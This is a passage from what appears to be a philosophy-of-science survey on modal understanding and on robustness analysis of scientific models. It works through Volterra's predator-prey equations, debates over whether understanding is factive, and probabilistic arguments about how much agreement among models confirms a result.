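Armond Duwell extended Le Bihan's account from phenomena to theories in *Understanding quantum phenomena and quantum theories* (2020). O'Reilly reports that Duwell distinguishes modal understanding of phenomena from two kinds that concern theories, which he calls internal and extensional.

Physicists do work towards understanding a theory as a separate achievement. Duwell's examples come from research that tries to characterize quantum mechanics by principles about information. Physicists in this field have asked, for instance, why the average in Bell's experiment can't exceed 2.83. Sandu Popescu and Daniel Rohrlich showed in 1994 that it could reach 4 in an imaginary theory that still doesn't let anyone send a signal faster than light. Nobody thinks this theory describes the world, but physicists can learn by comparing it with quantum mechanics that the ban on such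 signals can't be what limits quantum correlations.

Duwell also changed what the possibility space contains. Le Bihan's contains dependency structures in possible worlds, while Duwell's contains representations, such as models and theories, and the relations between them. A representation has to meet conditions of adequacy that depend on what scientists want it for. O'Reilly gives the example of a pen falling to the floor. In Newton's mechanics, the pen falls because of a force that depends on its mass, the Earth's mass and the distance between them. In Aristotle's physics, it falls because it consists mostly of the element earth, whose natural place is at the centre of the world. Both representations belong to the possibility space for the falling pen. Comparing them shows that Newton's can take the pen's particular mass into account, while Aristotle's has no satisfactory way to do so.

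This version is closer to practice, since scientists can compare two models directly but have no access to other possible worlds. Its drawback is that two representations can describe the same dependency structure, as when the same mechanics is written in terms of forces or in terms of energies. Learning the second may be very useful, but it doesn't reveal another way for the pen to fall. So on Duwell's version, counting representations doesn't establish how many ways the phenomenon could arise. Scientists may also mistake knowledge of the representations for knowledge of the phenomenon, and this risk is the most common objection to the modal view in general.

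### Did the phlogiston theorists understand fire?

In *No Understanding Without Explanation* (2013), Michael Strevens defended what he calls the simple view, that a person understands a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a correct explanation of it. Grasping an explanation takes more than knowing facts. Someone may know that water contains hydrogen and oxygen and still not understand its properties, because that requires seeing how the atoms are related within the molecule. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. According to Strevens, historians today may understand the phlogiston theory well, but the chemists who believed it did not understand combustion well, because the theory is incorrect.

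On Strevens's view, a false theory gives its users understanding only of the theory itself. Le Bihan replies that this objection confuses understanding the world with understanding the phenomena. Understanding the world means knowing what it is actually like. The phenomena are how the world appears to us, and they can arise in many ways besides the actual one. Le Bihan thinks it begs the question to define "understanding the phenomena" as understanding how they actually arise, because that makes Strevens right by definition.

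She also gives a positive argument. Suppose that some dependency structure produces our phenomena in another possible world. If that world were actual, everyone would agree that a person who knew how the structure works understood the phenomena. That person's abilities are the same whichever world is actual, so she concludes that if we care about the phenomena and not about the world, we should be indifferent between the two cases.

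The argument is weaker than it looks, because many achievements depend on what the actual world is like. Someone who has memorized a map of a non-existent town has the same abilities as someone who has memorized a map of Paris, and would know the way around the town if it existed, but it doesn't follow that they know the way around anywhere. Strevens can say that understanding also depends on the actual world, so a skill that would count as understanding if the world were different is not enough.

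Le Bihan's reply is more convincing for theories that fit the phenomena equally well. An expert in Bohm's theory and an expert in Everett's can both answer every question about what an experiment would show if someone changed the equipment. If one theory turned out to be correct, it would be strange to conclude that the other expert had never understood anything about quantum phenomena. The phlogiston theory, by contrast, fit only some of the phenomena. It gave a reasonable account of why a candle goes out in a closed jar, since the air could absorb only so much phlogiston. But it implied that metals should get lighter when they burn, because they lose phlogiston, and many get heavier. On Le Bihan's account, the phlogiston chemists understood combustion a little, to the extent that their theory yielded it. One could take this as a fair verdict on the chemists or as an objection to the account.

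The chemists also mistook a merely possible way for fire to arise for the actual one. In the terms used earlier, "possibly (p because q)" can be true when "p because q" is false. So a modern historian can have the same skill with the phlogiston theory without the chemists' false belief. Some of Strevens's opposition to modal understanding loses its force if such understanding requires distinguishing the two claims, but Le Bihan's definition doesn't say whether it does.

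The modal view is about repeatable phenomena rather than single events. If the owner took the laptop home, the manager doesn't understand why it is missing, however many routes the manager has tested, but does understand how laptops can disappear from locked rooms. Understanding a single event requires a correct explanation, but it is less clear that understanding a repeatable phenomenon does.

Critics also worry that the view is too permissive. Le Bihan answers that creationism, for example, recovers little of the phenomena and has no interesting relations to other theories, so it yields very little understanding. A harder case is a theory that posits a demon who produces exactly the observations we make. This theory recovers all the phenomena, but its proponent has to adjust the demon's wishes for each new observation and cannot say in advance what would happen if something changed. Le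 Bihan says such ad hoc theories give less ability to navigate than a rival whose own resources yield the phenomena. The demon still counts as a possible structure, though, so her defence rests entirely on the claim that the demon theory gives less understanding than its rivals.

### What has to be true?

The dispute with Strevens is part of a wider one about whether understanding is factive, meaning that its content has to be true. Catherine Elgin argued in *True Enough* (2017) that it isn't, because science owes so much of its success to idealizations. Rice (2021), in *Understanding Realism*, agrees that the best models are full of falsehoods but distinguishes a model from what scientists learn with it. For Rice, a person understands a phenomenon by grasping true information about how it would or wouldn't change if other things changed, and by connecting this information to what they already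 know. Scientists can get this information from models that are badly wrong about their targets.

The closely related extraction view is more explicit that falsehoods enable understanding without becoming part of its content, which contains only the truths that scientists extract. The false claim that molecules have no size forms no part of anyone's understanding of gases, but a physicist can learn from the ideal gas law that their size hardly affects the pressure of a dilute gas. The falsehood may still be indispensable for discovering this truth.

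Strevens can accept this example, because he holds that a good idealization correctly implies that the distorted factor makes no difference to what the scientist wants to explain. Rice, in a chapter of the book edited by Knuuttila and colleagues, objects that other idealizations distort factors that do make a difference. The Hardy–Weinberg model in genetics assumes an infinite population that mates at random, with no selection, migration or mutation. If two variants of a gene have frequencies p and q, the three genotypes have frequencies p², 2pq and q² from the next generation on. For example, if 70 per cent of individuals carry two copies of one variant and 30 per cent carry two copies of the other, then in the next generation 49 per cent carry two copies of the first, 9 per cent carry two copies of the second, and 42 per cent carry one of each. The proportions then stay the same. Biologists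 learn from the model that inheritance alone doesn't remove genetic variation. Rice argues that a more realistic model would show this less well, because the derivation depends on the unrealistic assumptions.

A defender of Strevens could reply that this, too, is a truth about actual populations, in which selection and chance change the frequencies and inheritance doesn't. This seems right, and it makes the example less damaging than Rice suggests. Cosmological models that change the fundamental constants are a better example for Rice. They describe universes that no intervention could bring about, and cosmologists use them to find out how planet formation depends on the constants.

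In 2021 Rice still thought that a person who understands the motion of the planets needs true beliefs about how they move. In the later chapter, Rice goes further and argues that every possibility a person grasps adds some understanding, even if the person fails to grasp what is true of the actual world and even if nobody is interested in the possibility. This is close to Le Bihan's position, except that she describes understanding as a skill and Rice describes it as a grasp of truths. Rice's later view also makes understanding very easy to gain. A manager who learns that a thief could have worn a blue coat, then a green one, gains a little understanding each time. Le Bihan's second and third levels help here because they give weight to how the possibilities are related, and the colour of the coat doesn't affect which locks or guards would work.

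Le Bihan's view of truth is less clear. In 2017 she doubted that partial truth explains why a false model is useful, since scientists usually can't tell which parts are true. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* (2021) interprets Elgin as holding that a model's value ultimately depends on its partial accuracy, and that its falsehoods merely help scientists reach the truths in it. This reading of Elgin need not mean that Le Bihan changed her mind. If she accepts the claim herself, however, she needs to say what a model is accurate about, because a model can accurately describe how a phenomenon arises in some possible world while being wrong about the actual one. Her 2017 account requires only accuracy about a possible world.

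Others don't require an explanation for understanding but still require accuracy. In *Beyond explanation*, Finnur Dellsén proposes that a person understands a phenomenon by grasping a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what the phenomenon depends on and what depends on it. In *Modal Understanding*, a 2018 conference paper, Duwell disputes the view of Strevens and others that explanations are essential to understanding. Defenders of that view can reply that whenever someone seems to understand without an explanation, a correct one would give them greater understanding.

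Bell's theorem is a good test of that answer. Suppose physicists established that Bohm's theory is true. They would have a correct explanation of the correlations, which the theorem doesn't provide, and would know much more about the world. But they might still not know that every local theory with single results and independent choices must fail. Someone who had proved the theorem would know this, even without knowing which theory is true.

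## How is agreement among models tested?

Ecologists seldom have a theorem as general as Bell's. They usually start from one model, change it in some way, and check whether a result that interests them still holds. This procedure is called robustness analysis, and a result that still holds after the change is called robust.

The models have to be related. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen remark that nobody would call it robustness analysis to look for a result shared by fusion plasma models and Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation. Modellers create the alternatives by modifying a starting model, so they know how the models differ.

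Weisberg turned Levins's idea into a procedure with four steps:

1. Find a result that several different models of a phenomenon share.
2. Find the structure common to the models that produces this result.
3. Interpret the structure as something in the world and state the robust theorem that links it to the result, other things being equal.
4. Vary the models further to find out when the theorem fails.

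The steps don't have to come in this order. Levins was already taking the fourth step when he modified the logistic equation to include losses to outside predators and saw that the result about high rates of increase could reverse.

### Fishing in the Adriatic

Weisberg's main example is the Volterra principle, which in its best-known form holds that a poison that kills both predators and prey raises the number of prey. The principle grew out of fishery statistics from the Adriatic, which showed that predatory fish became more common relative to their prey during the First World War, when there was less fishing. When fishing recovered after the war, the ratio shifted back in favour of the prey. The mathematician Vito Volterra had already built a model to explain these statistics when Egon Pearson disputed them in 1927.

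If V is the number of prey and P the number of predators, the model is

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP.

Without predators, the prey grow at rate r. Each predator catches a fraction a of the prey per unit of time, each prey eaten results in b new predators, and predators die at rate m.

The prey population is constant when its growth equals its losses, so r = aP and P = r/a. The predator population is constant when births equal deaths, so abV = m and V = m/(ab). With r = 1, a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and m = 0.5, there are 10 prey and 10 predators, which can be read as thousands.

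Now suppose that fishing, or a poison, kills both species at an extra rate of 0.2. The prey's growth rate falls from 1 to 0.8 and the predators' death rate rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The new equilibrium is P = 0.8/0.1 = 8 and V = 0.7/0.05 = 14. There are more prey than before, even though the fishing or poison kills them too.

Each species' equation fixes the number of the other species. Predators that die faster need more food to replace themselves, so their population holds steady only when prey are more plentiful. Prey that grow more slowly can support fewer predators. A poison that killed only the prey would therefore reduce the number of predators to 8 but leave the number of prey at 10.

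The populations in this model normally rise and fall in endless cycles around the equilibrium. Dividing the first equation by V gives the prey's per-capita growth rate, r − aP, which must average zero over a complete cycle because the prey population ends where it started. So the average of P is r/a, and by the same argument the average of V is m/(ab). These averages equal the equilibrium values, so the equilibrium values can be compared with fishery statistics.

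Few population biologists today consider the model realistic. Small additions to the equations can also change its behaviour completely, for example by turning the endless cycles into a spiral towards the equilibrium. An ecologist therefore has good reason to ask whether the principle depends on the details of Volterra's equations.

### Parameters, structure and representation

In *The Robust Volterra Principle*, Weisberg and Reisman (2008) distinguished three kinds of robustness by what the modeller changes, and claimed that the Volterra principle has all three.

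To test parameter robustness, a modeller keeps the equations and changes the numbers in them. In Volterra's model one can do this for all values at once, because V = m/(ab) increases with m whatever a and b are, and P = r/a decreases when r does. This holds as long as the poison kills prey more slowly than they reproduce, since otherwise both species die out. More complicated models have no such formula, so modellers have to run them many times with different settings.

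Some fields call this sensitivity analysis, but that name often covers broader questions about how a model's output depends on its inputs. In Volterra's model, for example, doubling m doubles the number of prey, while doubling r leaves it unchanged. These facts help researchers decide which quantities to measure carefully, whereas a robustness test checks only whether the poison still raises the number of prey.

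To test structural robustness, the modeller changes the assumptions that the equations express. Volterra's prey would multiply without limit if there were no predators. A second model corrects this by multiplying their growth by 1 − V/K, where K is the number that the environment can support:

dV/dt = rV(1 − V/K) − aVP.

The predators' equation stays the same, so V is still 10 before the poison and 14 after it. With K = 50, the number of predators is (1 − 10/50)/0.1 = 8 before the poison and (1 − 14/50 − 0.2)/0.1 = 5.2 after it. The principle still holds, but the number of predators falls more than in Volterra's model because the extra prey now crowd each other.

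A poorer environment changes the outcome in a different way. If K is 15, there are 10 prey and about 3.3 predators before the poison. With the poison, the predators need 14 prey to survive, but the prey can reach only 12 even without predators. So the predators die out, and the number of prey still rises, from 10 to 12.

Tests of structure may concern two types of assumptions. Substantial assumptions describe causes for which there is evidence, such as prey competing for food. Others serve only to make the mathematics manageable. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen point out that the two types can be hard to vary separately, since describing a cause more realistically may require equations that nobody can solve.

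Representational robustness is whether a result holds across different kinds of model. Volterra's equations describe whole populations, whose sizes change smoothly and can be fractional. An individual-based model is a computer simulation that tracks each animal as it moves around a grid, eats, breeds and dies, partly at random. Weisberg and Reisman built two such models of predation and found the Volterra principle in them, though their first attempt failed.

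Disagreement among models may be more useful than agreement. Kevin Zollman modelled scientists who test two rival theories and share their results, and found that a community can do better when its members communicate less. Several models of a different type gave similar results. AnneMarie Borg and colleagues then modelled scientists as exchanging arguments, and did not get this result. They traced the difference to assumptions that the earlier models lacked, which helped identify the kinds of research to which Zollman's result applies.

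All three tests differ from checking whether independent measurements agree. An ecologist might count predatory fish with nets and again with sonar. Nets miss small fish and sonar can confuse one species with another, but both counts depend on the fish that are there, so it would be a strange coincidence if both were wrong by the same amount. In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt treated this practice and robustness analysis as varieties of one strategy, because in both the investigator looks for what stays the same across partly independent routes. But an ecologist who adds the factor 1 − V/K to an equation hasn't collected any new information about the fish. The models with and without that factor agree for mathematical reasons, regardless of what lives in the Adriatic. This leaves open whether such agreement can still count as evidence.

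### When predators get in each other's way

So far only the prey have limited their own numbers. Predators may do so too, for instance by fighting over territory. A third model keeps Volterra's equation for the prey and adds a loss to the one for the predators:

dP/dt = abVP − mP − cP².

The prey's equation still fixes the number of predators at 10 before the poison and 8 after it. But the predators now need enough food to make up for their fights as well as their ordinary deaths, so V = (m + cP)/(ab). With c = 0.2, the poison lowers the number of prey from (0.5 + 2)/0.05 = 50 to (0.7 + 1.6)/0.05 = 46.

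To see when this happens, let the poison kill both species at an extra rate d. Then P = (r − d)/a, and

V = [m + d + c(r − d)/a]/(ab) = [m + cr/a + d(1 − c/a)]/(ab).

The number of prey rises with d only if 1 − c/a is positive, which requires c to be less than a. Since a is 0.1 here, the principle holds when c is below 0.1. At c = 0.05 the number of prey rises from 20 to 22, and at c = 0.1 it stays at 30.

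The condition has a simple ecological meaning. Each predator adds a to the death rate of the prey and c to the death rate of the other predators. The poison directly raises the predators' death rate by 0.2, but it also removes two predators, which lowers each survivor's death rate by 0.4 when c is 0.2. The survivors' death rate therefore falls by 0.2 overall, so they can maintain their numbers on fewer prey. If the poison harms the two species unequally, the number of prey rises only when the ratio of the predators' extra death rate to the prey's is greater than c/a. With c = 0.2, the poison would have to be more than twice as deadly to predators as to prey.

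The phrase "other things being equal" in the robust theorem has to exclude some permanent features of the system as well as outside disturbances, such as a change in the weather or the food supply while the poison is at work. In the third model, the predators fight just as readily before the poison as after it, and nothing else changes either, but the principle still fails. If the phrase excludes whatever would make the theorem false, however, the theorem can't fail and is useless to someone deciding whether to spray a field. By working out the condition c < a, a modeller replaces part of the vague phrase with something an ecologist could try to measure.

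The condition also helps to choose between two published versions of the theorem. In Weisberg's earlier version, the common structure was that the number of predators depends mostly on how fast the prey grow, and the number of prey mostly on how fast the predators die. Weisberg and Reisman replaced this with negative coupling, in which more predators lead to fewer prey and more prey lead to more predators. They claimed that, other things being equal, a general poison raises the number of prey and lowers the number of predators in any negatively coupled two-species system.

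The third model is negatively coupled for every value of c, so the newer version of the principle gives the wrong answer when c is above 0.1, unless "other things being equal" excludes those cases. The older version does better because its word "mostly", which looks imprecise, can express exactly the condition that the principle needs in this model. In the formula for V, a small increase in m affects the prey more than an equal increase in r exactly when c is less than a.

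### One general model

Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, approached the problem differently. Instead of collecting models one by one, Räz wrote down a general model, of a type that the biologist Georgii Gause had introduced in 1934:

dV/dt = rV·f(V) − p(V)·P

dP/dt = p(V)·P − mP.

Here f describes how crowding affects the prey's growth, and p is how much each predator eats when there are V prey. Räz assumed only that, as prey become more numerous, f never increases and p always increases. Volterra's model is the case where f is 1 and p is proportional to V, apart from a choice of units that removes b. The second model is the case where f is 1 − V/K. The general model also covers predators that become full when prey are abundant, another case Weisberg had examined.

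Räz proved a result about the ratio of predators to prey, which at equilibrium is

P/V = r·f(V)/p(V).

The predator population is constant when p(V) = m. A poison raises m, so p(V) must rise, which requires more prey. On the right-hand side, r is now smaller, f(V) is no larger than before and p(V) is larger, so the ratio of predators to prey must fall. The argument holds for every f and p that meet the assumptions, as long as both species survive.

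In this proof, the poison lowers r, which also weakens the effect of crowding in the second model. If the poison acts this way, the second model would end with 5.76 predators instead of 5.2. The proof also holds if the poison is a separate loss.

The third model lies outside Räz's theorem, because the general equations leave no room for predators that interfere with one another. Räz mentioned predator interference as a matter for further work. The ratio falls in the third model nonetheless:

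| Model | Prey | Predators | Predators per prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volterra's | 10 → 14 | 10 → 8 | 1.00 → 0.57 |
| Limited prey, K = 50 | 10 → 14 | 8 → 5.2 | 0.80 → 0.37 |
| Interfering predators, c = 0.2 | 50 → 46 | 10 → 8 | 0.20 → 0.17 |

The ratio of predators to prey falls in the third model whatever the value of c. Dividing V by P gives V/P = (m/P + c)/(ab), and a poison raises m and lowers P, so the number of prey per predator always rises. The principle therefore holds for the ratio, even though it fails for absolute numbers. The ratio is the right quantity for the Adriatic, where the puzzle concerned the relative numbers of predators and prey. A farmer whose pests are the prey cares about how many there are, and a better ratio doesn't help if a poison leaves more of them. A modeller therefore needs an exact statement of the result before testing whether it is robust.

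Räz also argued that Weisberg and Reisman's wording is incorrect for a reason unrelated to predators. When prey are scarce, each one may reproduce faster if it has more neighbours, so f increases. If f doubles as the prey in Volterra's model increase from 10 to 14, the poison raises the number of predators from 10 to 0.8 × 2/0.1 = 16, even though the system is negatively coupled.

This counterexample is less damaging than it seems, because its equilibrium is unstable. The populations move away from it, so their actual numbers need not follow it. Räz was aware of this problem and held that stable counterexamples exist, but argued for them by comparing the slopes of f and p, when the relevant comparison is between their proportional changes. In Räz's general model, the equilibrium is stable only if the number of predators that the prey can support falls as prey become more numerous. When it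 is stable, a light dose of poison must lower the number of predators as it raises the number of prey, as Weisberg and Reisman claimed. A stable counterexample needs a dose heavy enough to move the number of prey all the way across a range in which prey help each other. The third model is a more serious problem for Weisberg and Reisman's wording, since its equilibrium is always stable and even a light dose lowers the number of prey when c exceeds a.

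The model with easily sated predators can settle into a permanent cycle. In Volterra's model, the average numbers of predators and prey over a cycle equal their equilibrium numbers, but the argument that shows this doesn't carry over to the model with sated predators. Räz pointed out that Weisberg had given no replacement argument, so it remains unclear whether Volterra's principle describes the average numbers in that model.

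A general model has a clear advantage over a collection of separate ones because it establishes what makes them agree. Weisberg's models agree because of the behaviour of f and p. Weisberg had anticipated that a general model could sometimes cover the separate ones but didn't expect this to be typical, since the models may come from different mathematical frameworks. For example, no set of equations obviously has both Volterra's model and a simulation of individual fish as special cases. Räz suggested looking for a general model when the separate ones use the same kind of mathematics and reach exactly the same result by similar reasoning.

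The search for a common reason behind an agreement may sometimes fail because there is none. The thirteenth digit of both π and e is 9, counting the digit before the decimal point, and as far as anyone knows there is no common reason. Two models might also agree without one. Suppose that one model drops a false assumption, a second drops a different one, and both still give the original result. It doesn't follow that the result would survive dropping both assumptions together, because each model may rely on the false assumption that the other drops.

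### One method or several?

Weisberg and Reisman presented the three kinds of robustness as parts of one investigation that together support the Volterra principle. Houkes and Vaesen, in *Robust!* (2012), argued that the three kinds differ too much to be combined in this way. Each test begins with the choice of a set of models, which they call a model family. A test of parameters covers models with the same equations, and a test of structure covers a wider family. The resulting theorem applies only to systems that some member of the chosen family represents, a qualification missing from Weisberg's four steps.

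They illustrated this with research on how new technologies replace old ones. Saviotti and Mani simulated technologies that compete according to equations like Volterra's. When competition was strong and new technologies arrived quickly, old ones disappeared at least as fast as new ones appeared, over a range of growth rates and strengths of competition. But every model in the range assumed that competition drives the process. In other well-known models, technologies spread because buyers imitate each other, and varying the strength of competition can't show whether the result would hold in those models.

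The tests also yield different sorts of conclusion. Varying a parameter usually produces an interval, such as the values of c for which the number of prey rises. The models already share their equations, so Weisberg's second step, the search for a common structure, is normally unnecessary.

Houkes and Vaesen saw the widest gap between these two tests and changes of representation. In Weisberg and Reisman's first individual-based model, one or both species always died out, whatever the settings. Weisberg and Reisman didn't count this against the Volterra principle. They concluded that they needed a model in which both species survive, and they got one by adding a limit on the environment's capacity. In Houkes and Vaesen's view, the principle was serving as a design requirement for the new model, so reproducing it didn't test the principle. This is a fair criticism of how Weisberg and Reisman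 used the finished model, but the first model's failure did show that predators and prey aren't guaranteed to coexist when they are modeled as separate animals, and the principle presupposes that they can.

Houkes and Vaesen also considered a case in which scientists already trust two very different types of model. Nuclear physicists sometimes treat the nucleus as a drop of liquid and sometimes as particles arranged in shells. They accept the results of each type within its proper area, so Houkes and Vaesen think physicists learn little from finding that the other type gives the same result.

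Finally, they claim that the three kinds of robustness can't be added together. A result that survives changes to both parameters and structure is not twice as robust as one that survives only changes to parameters, because each test holds fixed what another varies. They allow that the results of these tests can be combined to some extent when a modeller is only exploring what models do. Exploration sometimes seems to require combining them, as in the third model. Adding the term cP² changes the model's structure, but we can't tell whether the number of prey will rise without also specifying how large c is.

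## Does agreement make a result more likely to be true?

Suppose an ecologist varies a model's numbers, structure and type of mathematics, and the result holds every time. In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, Orzack and Sober (1993) denied that this agreement is evidence for the result.

### Orzack and Sober's dilemma

Suppose every model in a set implies a result R. If biologists know that at least one of the models is true, they can conclude that R is true. If they know that all the models are false, they can't conclude anything about R, because false assumptions can have both true and false consequences. If they don't know whether any of the models is true, the agreement doesn't prove R either.

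Agreement therefore seldom helps to show that R is true. A biologist who knows which model is true can derive R from that model and ignore the others. The others matter only to someone who knows that the set contains a true model but can't tell which one it is. Population biologists are rarely in that position, since they know that all their models contain idealizations.

When all the models are false, they may agree only because they share some mathematics. For example, many models of a fish population, including the simplest model of unlimited growth and the logistic model, let its size change smoothly and take any positive value. Because of this, in both of these models a population recovers once fishing stops, even if only a thousandth of a fish is left. But a real population won't recover if its last two fish are both male.

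In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) replied that this argument does not address his problem. In formal logic, a model that is partly true and partly false is false, but most scientific models are partly true and partly false, and scientists want to know what follows from the true part. Let C be the core that the models share, and let V₁, V₂ and so on be the parts that vary. If C and V₁ together imply R, and C and V₂ together imply R, then C implies R whenever V₁ or V₂ holds. If the list of V's covers every admissible alternative, C implies R on its own.

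For example, if a result follows both when prey can hide and when they can't, an ecologist doesn't need to find out whether they can. Most idealizations have more than one alternative. Crowding could slow a population's growth in infinitely many ways, and a modeller will try only a few of them. Levins accepted that a modeller who has covered a wide range of alternatives can claim only that the models' shared assumptions usually imply the result. He thought this was unexciting as mathematics but possibly good biology.

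On this account, agreement supports a conditional claim, and a biologist needs evidence for C to get from there to R. In terms of probability,

P(R) ≥ P(C) × P(R given C).

If an ecologist is 80 per cent sure that the core describes a particular lake, and 90 per cent sure that R will occur there if the core does describe it, then R has a probability of at least 72 per cent. Studying more models can at best raise the 90 per cent figure, because the 80 per cent figure depends on observing the lake. If the ecologist were only 10 per cent sure that the core described the lake, perfect agreement among the models would guarantee only that R has a probability of at least 10 per cent.

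### Three models that may be copies

Levins wrote of "independent lies", and a simple calculation shows how much the evidence from agreement depends on independence. Suppose a result is as likely to be true as false before anyone consults a model, and each of three models yields it with probability 0.7 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. If one model yields the result, the probability that it is true rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

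If the models err independently, all three yield the result with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 if it is true and 0.3³ = 0.027 if it is false. When all three do yield it, its probability is

0.343/(0.343 + 0.027) ≈ 0.93.

Now suppose that there is a one-half chance that two of the models merely copy the third. Copies always agree, so the chance that all three yield the result is (0.343 + 0.7)/2 = 0.5215 if it is true and (0.027 + 0.3)/2 = 0.1635 if it is false. The probability of the result is then

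0.5215/(0.5215 + 0.1635) ≈ 0.76.

So the second and third models add only 0.06 to what the first one showed. Their agreement also makes copying more likely, raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.73. The effect grows with the number of models:

| Models that all yield the result | Probability if independent | Probability with an even chance of copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
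| 3 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.71 |

If some models may be copies of others, agreement among ten models is weaker evidence for a result than agreement among three. Even if the result is true, ten independent models of this quality would all yield it less than 3 per cent of the time, so ten that agree are almost certainly copies.

The example is unrealistic. A figure such as 0.7 has to come from a track record, which models lack if nobody can check their results. Real models are seldom exact copies or fully independent. They share some equations and code, and their builders have read the same textbooks. Modellers also know each other's results, and may adjust a model that gives an odd result.

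Another difference is that models don't yield results by chance. Given a model's assumptions, R either follows or it doesn't. McLoone, Orzack and Sober based an objection on this in 2025, which Lehtinen discusses in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*. The standard theory of probability describes ideal reasoners, who know every logical consequence of what they believe. For them, "this model implies R" already has probability 1 if it is true, so learning it can't make anything else more probable.

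Lehtinen replies that real modellers don't know all the consequences of their assumptions, so they can learn from a derivation. This seems right. Someone who bets on a distant digit of pi should change the bet once a computer has calculated the digit, although the digit was never a matter of chance. But modellers learn only what their models imply, and they still have to connect this with the world.

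### Does the mathematics already have support?

Weisberg makes this connection through what he calls low-level confirmation, which is evidence that a certain kind of mathematics can represent a certain kind of thing. Suppose a biologist has watched a population for 20 generations and found that it grows logistically. Predicting that the logistic model will keep giving the correct population size if growth stays logistic is much safer than the risky prediction that growth will stay logistic. Weisberg thinks scientists have earned confidence in the safer kind of claim by using such equations successfully. This confidence entitles them to treat a mathematical link between a core and a result as a causal one.

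Weisberg therefore agrees with Orzack and Sober that robustness analysis doesn't itself confirm anything. It finds robust theorems, which get their support from the framework in which modellers state them. Anyone applying a theorem to a particular lake must still show that the core is present there and that nothing prevents its usual effect.

A well-supported framework can still mislead on a particular point. Ecologists have good evidence that smooth equations describe large populations, but those equations also imply that a lake's fish population can recover from a thousandth of a fish. Weisberg claims only that most consequences of such models carry over to the systems they describe, so a modeller still needs to know whether R is one of them. One way to find out is to build a different kind of model, such as a simulation of individual fish. Robustness analysis may therefore matter more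 to confirmation than Weisberg allows.

He expects too much, though, when he suggests that if sufficiently varied models of a phenomenon all contain the same core, the real phenomenon very probably has a corresponding structure. Modellers usually choose the core first and then vary everything else, so the models share it by design.

### Clearing one suspect at a time

In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010), Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni argued that agreement among models can show that a particular false assumption isn't responsible for a result. One of their examples is Paul Krugman's 1991 model in geographical economics, which shows how manufacturing can gather in one region if large factories produce more cheaply and transport costs are low enough. To avoid having to model a transport industry, Krugman assumed that part of each shipment melts on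 the way, like an iceberg. Other economists later replaced this assumption with ordinary transport charges, and manufacturing still gathered in one region, so the melting assumption wasn't responsible for the result.

Kuorikoski and colleagues also wanted the derivations to be independent, meaning that deriving R from the core and one false assumption shouldn't change anyone's expectation of deriving it from the core and another. Margherita Harris objected that it should, because both derivations use the same core. Lehtinen now accepts this point but uses it to defend robustness analysis. He argues that if one successful derivation makes modellers more confident that the next will succeed, it must be because it has made them more confident in the core, which is what defenders of robustness analysis have been claiming.

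In *Buyer Beware* (2011), Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova replied to the defenders that modellers can usually replace only some of a model's idealizations. An economist who replaces the iceberg assumption may still assume that all consumers have the same tastes. If the result depends on that assumption, models that share it will agree however much they differ in other ways. The predator models had this weakness, because adding a limit on the prey's food supply could not have revealed that the number of prey after a poisoning depends on how much the predators fight.

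Lehtinen (2015), in *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness*, takes Odenbaugh and Alexandrova to require that modellers list every possible alternative, try them all, and be sure that the true one is among them. He replies that this is a standard for establishing a result, whereas the question is whether agreement makes it more probable. Suppose a modeller thinks the core and four false assumptions are equally likely to be the source of a result. Ruling out one of the false assumptions raises the probability that the core is the source from 20 to 25 per cent, even though the other three remain possible sources.

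The alternatives tried do not always have to include the true one. If a result holds when no prey can hide and when nearly all can, and the size of the effect changes steadily in between, then it also holds for the true proportion of prey that can hide, even if nobody knows that proportion.

In *Idealizations and Partitions*, Fuller and Schulz (2021) also defend robustness analysis against Odenbaugh and Alexandrova. *Robustness and Replication*, a 2022 conference paper, compares idealizations to the controlled conditions of an experiment. A chemist who keeps a sample at a constant temperature doesn't think temperatures are constant in nature, and repeats the experiment in other conditions to check that the control hasn't distorted the result. The comparison works well for idealizations that modellers can vary, but it doesn't help with the ones that worried Odenbaugh and Alexandrova, which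 modellers can't vary.

### Can old evidence count for more?

Evidence can support a claim even when the claim doesn't imply the evidence. Lehtinen takes an example from the philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin. The theory of continental drift implies that the direction of magnetic north, as recorded in rocks, has changed over time, and that the climate of any piece of land has changed too. Magnetic stripes in the lava of the ocean floor directly support the first claim. This supports the theory, and therefore also the claim about climate, even though that claim is not about magnetism.

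This reasoning is harder to apply to models, because a model has many separate assumptions. Suppose a model yields one result that observations confirm and another that nobody can test yet. If the two results come from different assumptions, the observations have no bearing on the untested one. Replacing assumptions one at a time helps to show whether the results have a common source. If both results persist as fewer of the original assumptions remain, a common source is more likely, and the existing observations count for more in favour of the untested result. Robustness analysis does not itself confirm either result, but it helps to determine which results the observations support.

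Lehtinen's own example is from climate science, but the predator models can illustrate the same point. Suppose that Volterra's model correctly predicts that predators become relatively more common when fishing declines, but wrongly predicts that the populations go through endless cycles. Nobody has yet tested its prediction that poisoning both species will increase the number of prey. When the modeller limits the food supply of the prey, the cycles disappear but the other two results remain. The evidence against the cycles therefore no longer counts against the prediction about poisoning. When the modeller then adds fights among the predators, the result about fishing still holds, but the prediction about poisoning can fail. The two results therefore depended on partly different assumptions, and the fishery records supported the prediction about poisoning less than they had seemed to.

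Lehtinen accepts that support can disappear in this way. The same demonstration of robustness may raise the probability of a result, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on the evidence and on what else modellers have derived. He suggests that philosophers disagree about robustness partly because they have different cases in mind. *Derivational Robustness and Indirect Confirmation* (Lehtinen 2017) describes another way support can build up. If several models yield the same prediction and each also has confirmed results of its own, all those results may count in favour of the prediction.

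A result may depend on a combination of assumptions, so Lehtinen proposes trying every combination. But ten assumptions with two versions each give 1,024 models, and thirty give more than a billion.

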